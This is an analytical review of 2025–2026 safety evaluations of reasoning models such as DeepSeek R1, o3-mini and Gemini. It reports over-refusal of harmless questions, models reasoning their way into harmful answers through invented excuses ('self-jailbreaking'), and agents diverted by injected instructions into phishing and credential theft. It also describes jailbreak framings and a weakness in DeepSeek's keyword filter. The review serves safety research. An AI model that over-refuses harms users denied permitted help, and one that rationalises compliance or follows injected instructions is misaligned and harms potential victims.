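Zhou and colleagues report a significant safety gap between open reasoning models and o3-mini, and their figures support this. The second closed model, Gemini 2.5, did not have the same safety advantage.

| Test | Measure | R1 | QwQ | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 |
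|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | Safety rate | 51.6% | 46.3% | 70.1% | 67.7% |
| MITRE | Safety rate | 7.4% | 18.8% | 80.9% | 50.0% |
| Code interpreter | Safety rate | 49.6% | 79.9% | 95.4% | 77.6% |
| Spear phishing | Safety rate | 0.0% | 3.5% | 95.0% | 4.0% |
| Jailbreak prompts | Attack success rate | 73.9% | 77.2% | 56.6% | 74.7% |
| Harmless XSTest questions | Full refusals | 3.2% | 1.2% | 7.2% | 1.2% |

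Gemini 2.5 was clearly safer than R1 on AIR-Bench, MITRE and the code interpreter tests. But it attacked the simulated victim in 96% of phishing conversations, and jailbreaks succeeded against it about as often as against R1 and R1-70B. On the code interpreter tests, it scored slightly below two open models, QwQ and V3.

In the phishing test, o3-mini differed from every other model in the study, attacking in only about 10 of 200 conversations. In all but one of those, it began only after several prompts, and in some it later identified the risk and stopped. It was also overcautious, refusing more harmless questions than any other model, yet its resistance to jailbreaks was still poor.

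Prompt injections succeeded 15.5% of the time against o3-mini and 40.2% against R1. The study lists an overall rate of 37.5% for Gemini 2.5, but this appears to be an error. Gemini's rates were about 2% for direct injections and 56% for indirect ones, which would combine to about 14% with the mix of attacks implied by the other models' results.

The SafeChain evaluation shows an even less consistent safety gap between open and closed models. The open QwQ-32B-Preview responded safely to 97.1% of StrongReject's harmful requests, compared with 89.5% for Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 84.7% for R1 and 76.4% for Moonshot's closed Kimi k1.5. On WildJailbreak prompts, R1 responded safely 62.8% of the time, Gemini 53.2% and Kimi 46.4%. Jiang and colleagues warn that external filters may have raised the closed models' scores, which makes R1's lead over them on WildJailbreak more notable.

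Two open models in the same evaluation show how much training choices can affect safety. Jiang's team lists Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the starting checkpoint of both QwQ-32B-Preview and NovaSky's Sky-T1, but QwQ-32B-Preview was safe on 97.1% of StrongReject requests and Sky-T1 on 51.4%. Both models have public weights, so openness can't account for the difference.

Safety can also differ between models from the same developer. In DeepSeek's own tests, 9.0% of responses from OpenAI's o1 were unsafe, compared with 22.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4o, close to R1's 25.2%. The 2025 evidence therefore points more to differences between developers and individual models than to a general gap between open and closed models.

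### How external filters affect the comparison

Researchers can usually reach a closed model only through its developer's service, which may have filters that block a prompt before it reaches the model or withdraw a response after the model writes it. Researchers see only the final result, and they often count a blocked prompt as a safe response. When they run an open model on their own computers, these filters are absent. A closed model can therefore look safer even if the two models would refuse equally often without the filters.

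In the widely cited *O3-MINI VS DEEPSEEK-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) gave 1,260 harmful prompts to a pre-release version of o3-mini and to a model they call DeepSeek-R1. That model was actually R1-70B, because the full R1 was too large for their hardware. The prompts covered 14 categories of harm and varied in writing style and persuasion technique.

GPT-3.5 graded the responses, and the researchers checked every response it labeled unsafe or could not classify. They confirmed 15 unsafe responses from o3-mini (1.2%) and 151 from R1-70B (12.0%). Both counts may be too low, because the researchers did not check the responses labeled safe.

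OpenAI's interface rejected 565 of the prompts as policy violations, apparently before they reached o3-mini, and the researchers counted all of these as safe. That leaves 695 prompts for the model itself:

$$\frac{15}{1260-565} = \frac{15}{695} \approx 2.2\%$$

This figure can't be compared directly with R1-70B's 12.0%, which covers all 1,260 prompts, including the 565 that were blocked in o3-mini's test. The paper does not give R1-70B's rate on the other 695. That rate could be anywhere from zero, if all 151 of R1-70B's unsafe responses were to the blocked prompts, to 21.7%, if none were. The test also doesn't show how o3-mini would have responded to the blocked prompts.

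Arrieta and colleagues acknowledge that they tested OpenAI's whole system. The tenfold gap they found helps someone choose between that service and an unfiltered copy of R1-70B, but it does not show how much better OpenAI trained its model to refuse.

Some of o3-mini's advantage in Zhou's tests probably comes from the model itself rather than from filters. It tended to start a phishing attack and then stop, which looks more like the model's own behavior than a filter blocking the conversation. But Zhou's team could not inspect OpenAI's safety mechanisms, so they could not measure how much the model and the filters each contributed.

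### DeepSeek's own filter

DeepSeek also runs an external filter, which it calls a risk control system, on its official service. After each round of conversation, the filter compares the user's message with a list of risky keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3 with a set of safety standards. V3 checks whether R1's response violates any of them, and the filter uses the result to decide whether to withdraw the response.

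DeepSeek tested its models with and without this filter. It treats the results for other developers' models as including whatever filters those developers use.

| Model | Unsafe, original questions | Unsafe, with jailbreaks | Rejected, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
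| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

Nearly all of R1's protection against these jailbreaks came from the filter. The model alone rejected 1.9% of the prompts, while the filtered service rejected 87.3%. With the filter on, jailbreaks produced fewer unsafe responses than the original questions, perhaps because the templates contained more of the listed keywords. The keyword check is also a potential weakness, because V3 never reviews a harmful conversation that contains no listed keyword.

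The filter also reduced unsafe responses to ordinary questions about illegal and criminal behavior, from 28.9% to 6.6%. DeepSeek writes that R1 performs "exceptionally well" in this category, but that describes the filtered service. The filter also made the service less informative, raising rejections across all the original questions from 5.6% to 27.3%.

People who download R1 get its weights but not the safety software that DeepSeek runs around them. For similar protection, they would have to build their own keyword list and run a second model to review conversations. DeepSeek published its review prompt and recommends that developers who offer R1 as a service add such a system, but someone who wants harmful answers has no reason to add one. The research organization FAR.AI found that further training can remove the safeguards built into models, including some closed models that customers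 can fine-tune.

### How the gap changed in later tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluated three DeepSeek models and four American ones in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

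CAISI also tested whether malicious instructions could divert AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In simulations, diverted agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials.

These results show a large gap between DeepSeek and the American developers, but not necessarily between open and closed models. The American group included gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and NIST gives only a combined jailbreak figure for the group. The US Commerce Secretary also presented the evaluation as proof of American dominance, so results from researchers outside the US government are a useful check.

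In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) at the Qatar Computing Research Institute tested 121 models, including R1, and scored each from 0 to 100 on several aspects of safety. Higher scores are better in every column below, so a high score on harmless requests means the model rarely refused them.

| Model | Weights | Jailbreak resistance | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
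| R1 | Open | 51.8 | 97.4 | 91.5 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 51.4 | 97.5 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 90.2 | 95.6 | 87.9 |
| Claude 4.5 | Closed | 98.5 | 97.0 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 3 | Closed | 70.3 | 93.2 | 94.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Open | 91.9 | 98.2 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Open | 99.5 | 85.6 | 79.6 |

R1 was about as safe as the newer models on harmful requests without a jailbreak, but several of them resisted jailbreaks far better. R1 and GPT-4o had nearly identical jailbreak scores, while GPT-5 scored almost 40 points higher. Open models also improved, and Qwen3.5-27B scored slightly higher than Claude 4.5. Part of the gap between R1 and other models in later tests therefore comes from improvements in those models.

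Deniz and colleagues tested closed models through their developers' services with filters on and ran open models locally. They grouped R1 with the closed systems, so its score may reflect a filter as well as the model. Qwen3.5-27B ran locally, which suggests that its resistance came from the model itself. But a high score does not guarantee protection against other attacks. Within a single jailbreak test, the models' best and worst categories differed by 47 points on average. Models that resisted jailbreaks better also tended to refuse more harmless requests.

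DeepSeek has since released more capable models. NIST describes DeepSeek V4 as the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had evaluated, based on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Those benchmarks measure ability, so they can't show whether V4 refuses harmful requests more reliably than R1.

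## What the reasoning text adds: harmful content and more detailed answers

R1 and the distilled models show their reasoning to the user, so a refusal in the final answer achieves little if the reasoning already includes instructions for doing the harmful thing. Zhou's and Jiang's teams each scored the reasoning text separately and found it less safe than the final answer, but they disagree about when the gap is large.

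### Scoring the reasoning text separately

Zhou and colleagues extracted the text between the think tags and had GPT-4o grade it with the same instructions as for the final answers. The table gives the safety rates.

| Test | R1, answer | R1, reasoning | R1-70B, answer | R1-70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 51.6% | 48.5% | 46.0% | 40.4% |
| MITRE | 7.4% | 4.8% | 22.3% | 20.2% |
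| Code interpreter | 49.6% | 38.9% | 43.2% | 35.0% |
| WildGuard jailbreaks | 33.2% | 18.9% | 28.7% | 15.3% |

The reasoning was less safe than the final answers in all eight comparisons. The MITRE gaps amount to only about ten responses for R1 and eight for R1-70B, while the jailbreak gap for R1 is about 116 responses out of 810. R1's attack success rate of 73.9% implies that 26.1% of its answers were safe, but the jailbreak comparison gives 33.2%, and the paper does not explain the difference. The gap between answers and reasoning is twice as large as this discrepancy, so R1's reasoning was probably still less safe than its answers.

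Zhou and colleagues found two kinds of response that explain the gap. In one, the model works out harmful material in its reasoning and refuses only at the end, so anyone who can read the reasoning still gets the material. For example, when asked how to break into the United Nations' networks, a model considered phishing emails and an attack through an outside supplier, then noted that this was illegal and declined.

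In other cases, the model notices the problem early and looks for something harmless to offer instead. Asked how to reword academic articles to get past plagiarism checkers, it reasoned about legitimate paraphrasing and then wrote a guide to citing sources. This probably does no real harm, since advice on honest paraphrasing helps any student. But GPT-4o had instructions to mark a text unsafe if anything in it helped with the malicious request, so it can mark even general remarks on the same topic unsafe. Zhou and colleagues agree that these cases are less severe. They do not report how common each kind of case is, so readers can't tell how much of the gap consists of usable harmful information.

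DeepSeek's own results suggest a narrower problem. In *DeepSeek-R1*, hiding the reasoning raised R1's HarmBench score without the external filter from 35.0% to 58.0%. On the other five public benchmarks, hiding the reasoning changed the score by about a point or less, and on two of them R1 scored slightly higher with the reasoning shown.

DeepSeek believes copyright requests explain the low HarmBench score, but it gives no breakdown that would confirm this. If it is right, R1 may reproduce song lyrics in its reasoning and leave them out of its answer, which is less worrying than leaking attack instructions.

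### When the reasoning and the answer differ

Jiang and colleagues split the responses of R1 and all six distilled models into reasoning and answer, and had Llama-Guard rate each part. The table shows how often each combination of ratings occurred, with all seven models pooled.

| Reasoning | Answer | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.7% | 6.5% |
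| Unsafe | Safe | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 34.8% | 36.5% |

These are shares of all responses. To see how well the reasoning predicts the answer, one has to divide by the number of responses with that kind of reasoning. For StrongReject this gives

$$P(\text{safe answer} \mid \text{unsafe reasoning}) = \frac{22.4}{22.4 + 34.8} \approx 39\%$$

$$P(\text{unsafe answer} \mid \text{safe reasoning}) = \frac{1.7}{1.7 + 41.1} \approx 4\%$$

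The same calculation for WildJailbreak gives 18% and 12%.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that safe reasoning may not always lead to a safe answer, and point out that only 41.1% of StrongReject responses were safe in both parts. That figure is low mainly because the reasoning was often unsafe. When the reasoning was safe, the answer was also safe 96% of the time on StrongReject and 88% on WildJailbreak. The results better support their other conclusion, that unsafe reasoning is likely to lead to an unsafe answer. Unsafe reasoning was followed by an unsafe answer 61% of the time on StrongReject and 82% on WildJailbreak. They describe recoveries from unsafe reasoning as occasional, but on StrongReject about two in five responses with unsafe reasoning still had a safe answer.

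Based on the table, a monitor that blocked every response with unsafe reasoning would have caught 95% of the unsafe answers on StrongReject and 85% on WildJailbreak. On StrongReject, it would also have blocked more than a third of the safe answers, although the reasoning that came with them may have deserved blocking.

The two studies' results differ on which requests produce the largest safety gap between answers and reasoning texts. In Jiang's data, 63.5% of answers and 42.8% of reasoning texts were safe on StrongReject's direct requests, but the rates were nearly equal on jailbreaks, at 57.1% and 55.5%. For R1, Zhou's team found a small gap on AIR-Bench's direct requests and a large one on jailbreaks. The studies used different judges and prompts, and six of Jiang's seven models were distilled, any of which could explain the different results.

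### Does the reasoning cause the unsafe answer?

Unsafe reasoning and unsafe answers might go together simply because some requests are harder to refuse than others. A better test is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Jiang and colleagues did this with the six distilled models in three ways:

- **No reasoning.** They supplied an empty reasoning block, so the model went straight to its answer.
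- **Short reasoning.** They supplied one fixed sentence, which said that the user was asking for this and that the model could answer without thinking much.
- **Lengthened reasoning.** Each time the model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, they removed it and in some cases put "Wait" in its place. They stopped after ten removals or 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

The table gives the safety rates on StrongReject with greedy decoding.

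| Model | Normal | None | Short | Lengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 19.2% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 31.0% |
| R1-7B | 36.4% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 42.2% |
| R1-8B | 46.6% | 99.7% | 98.1% | 61.3% |
| R1-14B | 42.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 73.2% |
| R1-32B | 50.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 76.4% |
| R1-70B | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |

All three changes made every model safer, and the same was true on WildJailbreak. Every model reached at least 89% there without reasoning, but lengthening the reasoning added only about 2 to 12 points.

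Removing the reasoning improves these scores partly because they cover the reasoning and the answer together, and an empty reasoning block can't contain anything harmful. But most of the improvement must come from safer answers. In the pooled StrongReject results, 63.5% of answers were safe when judged alone, while the models reached 95% or more without reasoning.

Longer reasoning also helped, though the reason is less obvious. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it gives the model more chances to reflect on what it has written and reject it. The larger models gained most (32 points for R1-70B, 6 for R1-7B), which would make sense if they are better at catching their own mistakes. The gain probably comes from more refusals at the end rather than from less harmful reasoning. With greedy decoding, the lengthened reasoning should begin with the same text as the normal reasoning, so any harmful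 passage would still be there. Llama-Guard apparently rated many of these responses safe anyway.

Both results may arise because the normal reasoning often stops after working out how to help but before reconsidering whether to help. Removing the reasoning avoids the first step, and lengthening it leaves room to reconsider.

The results also suggest that the distilled models can still refuse but that their reasoning often stops them from doing so. R1-70B started from a model that Meta had trained to refuse, and without reasoning it responded safely to all but one of the 310 requests, so distillation probably did not erase Meta's training. R1-7B did equally well, although its starting checkpoint had no safety training. Its refusals must therefore come from somewhere else, perhaps from the general samples in DeepSeek's training set.

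Switching off the reasoning is a poor remedy because it removes the ability people use these models for. Jiang and colleagues did not test harmless requests in these settings, so some of the gain may come from the models refusing harmful and harmless requests alike.

### Models that talk themselves into complying

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) studied one way reasoning can override a refusal. They gave 313 StrongReject prompts, with no jailbreak added, to nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including R1-7B and R1-8B. When they asked one model for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, its reasoning included a statement that this was a serious crime. The reasoning then raised the possibility that the user might be a security professional testing defenses, which the prompt had not mentioned, and the model wrote the plan.

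In self-jailbreaking, the model makes up the excuse for answering a harmful request, whereas in an ordinary jailbreak the user provides it. Zhou's team tried an ordinary jailbreak on R1, asking for help with forging medical documents and presenting the request as research for a journalist's story. R1's reasoning included a warning that the information could be misused, but R1 accepted the excuse and gave the steps.

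Yong and Bach report that harmful answers rose from under 5% before reasoning training to between 60% and 95% after it. They used GPT-5 to find sentences in the reasoning that made excuses for the request (self-jailbreaking), and checked its results against 250 reasoning texts they had labelled by hand. Of the texts GPT-5 flagged, 93.9% contained self-jailbreaking, and it found 93.0% of the texts that did. Between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, followed reasoning with at least one self-jailbreaking sentence. In more than 85% of these cases, the reasoning had also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal.

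This agrees with the experiment by Zhu and colleagues described earlier, in which fine-tuned models still registered that a request was harmful, but this no longer affected their answers. The high rates of harmful answers may be partly due to the test setup, since Yong and Bach fixed the reasoning at 500 tokens. Jiang's results suggest that longer reasoning would have led to more refusals.

Yong and Bach then tested whether the excuses contribute to harmful answers or merely accompany them. They used s1.1-7B, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already refused harmful requests, and the training examples contained none of the common excuses. When GPT-5 flagged a sentence as an excuse, the researchers had the model rewrite that sentence until it no longer contained an excuse, and kept everything before it the same.

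They compared how the two versions changed the model's internal activations along a "compliance" direction and a "perceived harmfulness" direction. They had computed these directions by giving the original Qwen model contrasting instructions, for example to comply or to refuse. The score at layer $\ell$ is

$$\frac{h_\ell \cdot v_\ell}{\lVert V \rVert}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation, $v_\ell$ is the direction at that layer, and $V$ joins the directions from all layers into one vector. Across 102 examples, the excuses raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived harmfulness score by 2.9. The rewritten sentences changed them by only −0.2 and 0.1. When the researchers pushed the activations back toward greater perceived harmfulness right after an excuse, the model refused more often.

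This is good evidence that the excuses change how the model processes the request. It is weaker evidence about the final answers, because the comparison of original and rewritten sentences measured activations, not how often a harmful answer became a refusal. An excuse does not always lead to compliance. After Yong and Bach retrained the Qwen model with as few as 50 safety examples added, it refused more than 95% of harmful requests, but about 37% of its safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking.

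Yong and Bach argue that self-jailbreaking explains why Jiang's models were much safer without reasoning, since a model that does not reason can't generate an excuse. This is probably part of the explanation, but at least 40% of the harmful answers in their own tests followed reasoning with no detected excuse, so there must be another cause too.

### How early does the reasoning settle the outcome?

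Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for the point in the reasoning at which a refusal becomes likely. They tested R1-7B, R1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt, each model wrote five reasoning texts, then five answers based on each text. An automatic grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully it complied.

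If the reasoning text does not affect the answer, answers that share a reasoning text should vary as much as answers that do not. Suppose instead that a model writes two reasoning texts for a prompt, and always refuses after one and fully complies after the other. The standard deviation of the scores is then 0.5 across all the answers but zero among answers that share a reasoning text. In all four models, scores varied substantially less among answers that shared a reasoning text. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation among such answers was only 0.003, so the reasoning text almost completely determined whether the model refused.

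For each model, R1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers then took 32 prompts whose outcome depended strongly on the reasoning. They had the model restart from successive points in its reasoning, ten times from each point. The outcome was often settled after the first sentence with R1-8B but became clear more gradually with GPT-OSS-20B.

Small differences in the opening wording could decide whether a model complied. For a prompt about identity theft, Yamaguchi and colleagues gave R1-8B different opening sentences and had it complete each one 15 times. Its average compliance score was 0.98 when the opening was "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" and 0.00 when the opening described someone else as asking the question. R1-7B showed a similar gap, with scores of 1.00 and 0.13, perhaps because both models learned the pattern from R1's outputs. The scores do not follow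 a simple rule, since an opening about figuring out how to educate someone on identity theft scored only 0.18 with R1-8B and 0.58 with R1-7B.

The fixed sentence in Jiang's short-reasoning experiment described the request as coming from the user, so its wording, as well as its length, may have encouraged refusals.

It also means that some of the excuses Yong and Bach found may have come after the outcome was nearly settled. But Yamaguchi's team chose prompts on which the reasoning was decisive, and the early pattern may not hold for other prompts. Neither study tested the full R1. The contrast with GPT-OSS-20B may come from distillation, from OpenAI's explicit safety training or from the difference in size.

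### Are the unsafe answers more harmful?

Zhou and colleagues also claim that the stronger a model's reasoning, the more harm its unsafe answers can do. The table gives the two reward models' helpfulness scores for unsafe AIR-Bench answers and Llama 3.3's 0-to-5 grades for phishing skill. Higher scores mean more help for the malicious user.

| Measure | R1 | V3 | R1-70B | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
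| ArmoRM helpfulness | 0.846 | 0.823 | 0.847 | 0.807 |
| QRM helpfulness | 0.142 | 0.038 | 0.086 | −0.005 |
| Phishing, persuasion | 3.78 | 2.58 | 2.31 | 2.12 |
| Phishing, rapport | 1.86 | 1.70 | 1.68 | 1.09 |
| Phishing, argumentation | 3.03 | 2.23 | 1.91 | 1.63 |
| Phishing, average | 2.89 | 2.17 | 1.96 | 1.61 |

The reasoning model scored higher in every comparison, but the AIR-Bench evidence is weak. The ArmoRM differences are only 0.023 and 0.040. The QRM differences look larger, at about 0.10 and 0.09, but QRM uses a different scale. R1's QRM score is nearly four times V3's, but this does not mean its answers are four times as helpful, because zero has no special meaning on that scale. The paper gives no margins of error and no examples of how much more useful an answer becomes when its score rises by 0.02. The agreement between the two reward models adds little support, because both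 are built on 8-billion-parameter Llama models and predict the same kinds of ratings.

A reward model may also give higher scores to long, well-organized answers even if the content is not useful. Zhou and colleagues observe that the reasoning models' answers were usually more detailed and structured, but they report no adjustment for length. DeepSeek guarded against this risk when it built R1's helpfulness reward model by making sure that the better and worse responses had similar lengths overall. Extra detail can make a harmful answer more useful, but only if the detail is correct, and neither reward model measured whether the instructions would work.

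The phishing results are stronger because the models had to converse with a simulated victim, and R1's lead over V3 is large, especially in persuasion. But the results do not support a general rule about reasoning. QwQ, a reasoning model, averaged 2.08, below the non-reasoning V3 at 2.17, and so did R1-70B. V3 is much larger than either, so size or general ability may matter more than reasoning.

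R1 and V3 are a fairer comparison because they share a base model, but DeepSeek also trained them differently in ways unrelated to reasoning. R1's unsafe answers scored higher than V3's, but R1 gave them less often on AIR-Bench, so the higher scores don't make it the more dangerous model overall. R1-70B, by contrast, gave unsafe answers more often than Llama 3.3, and those answers scored as more helpful.
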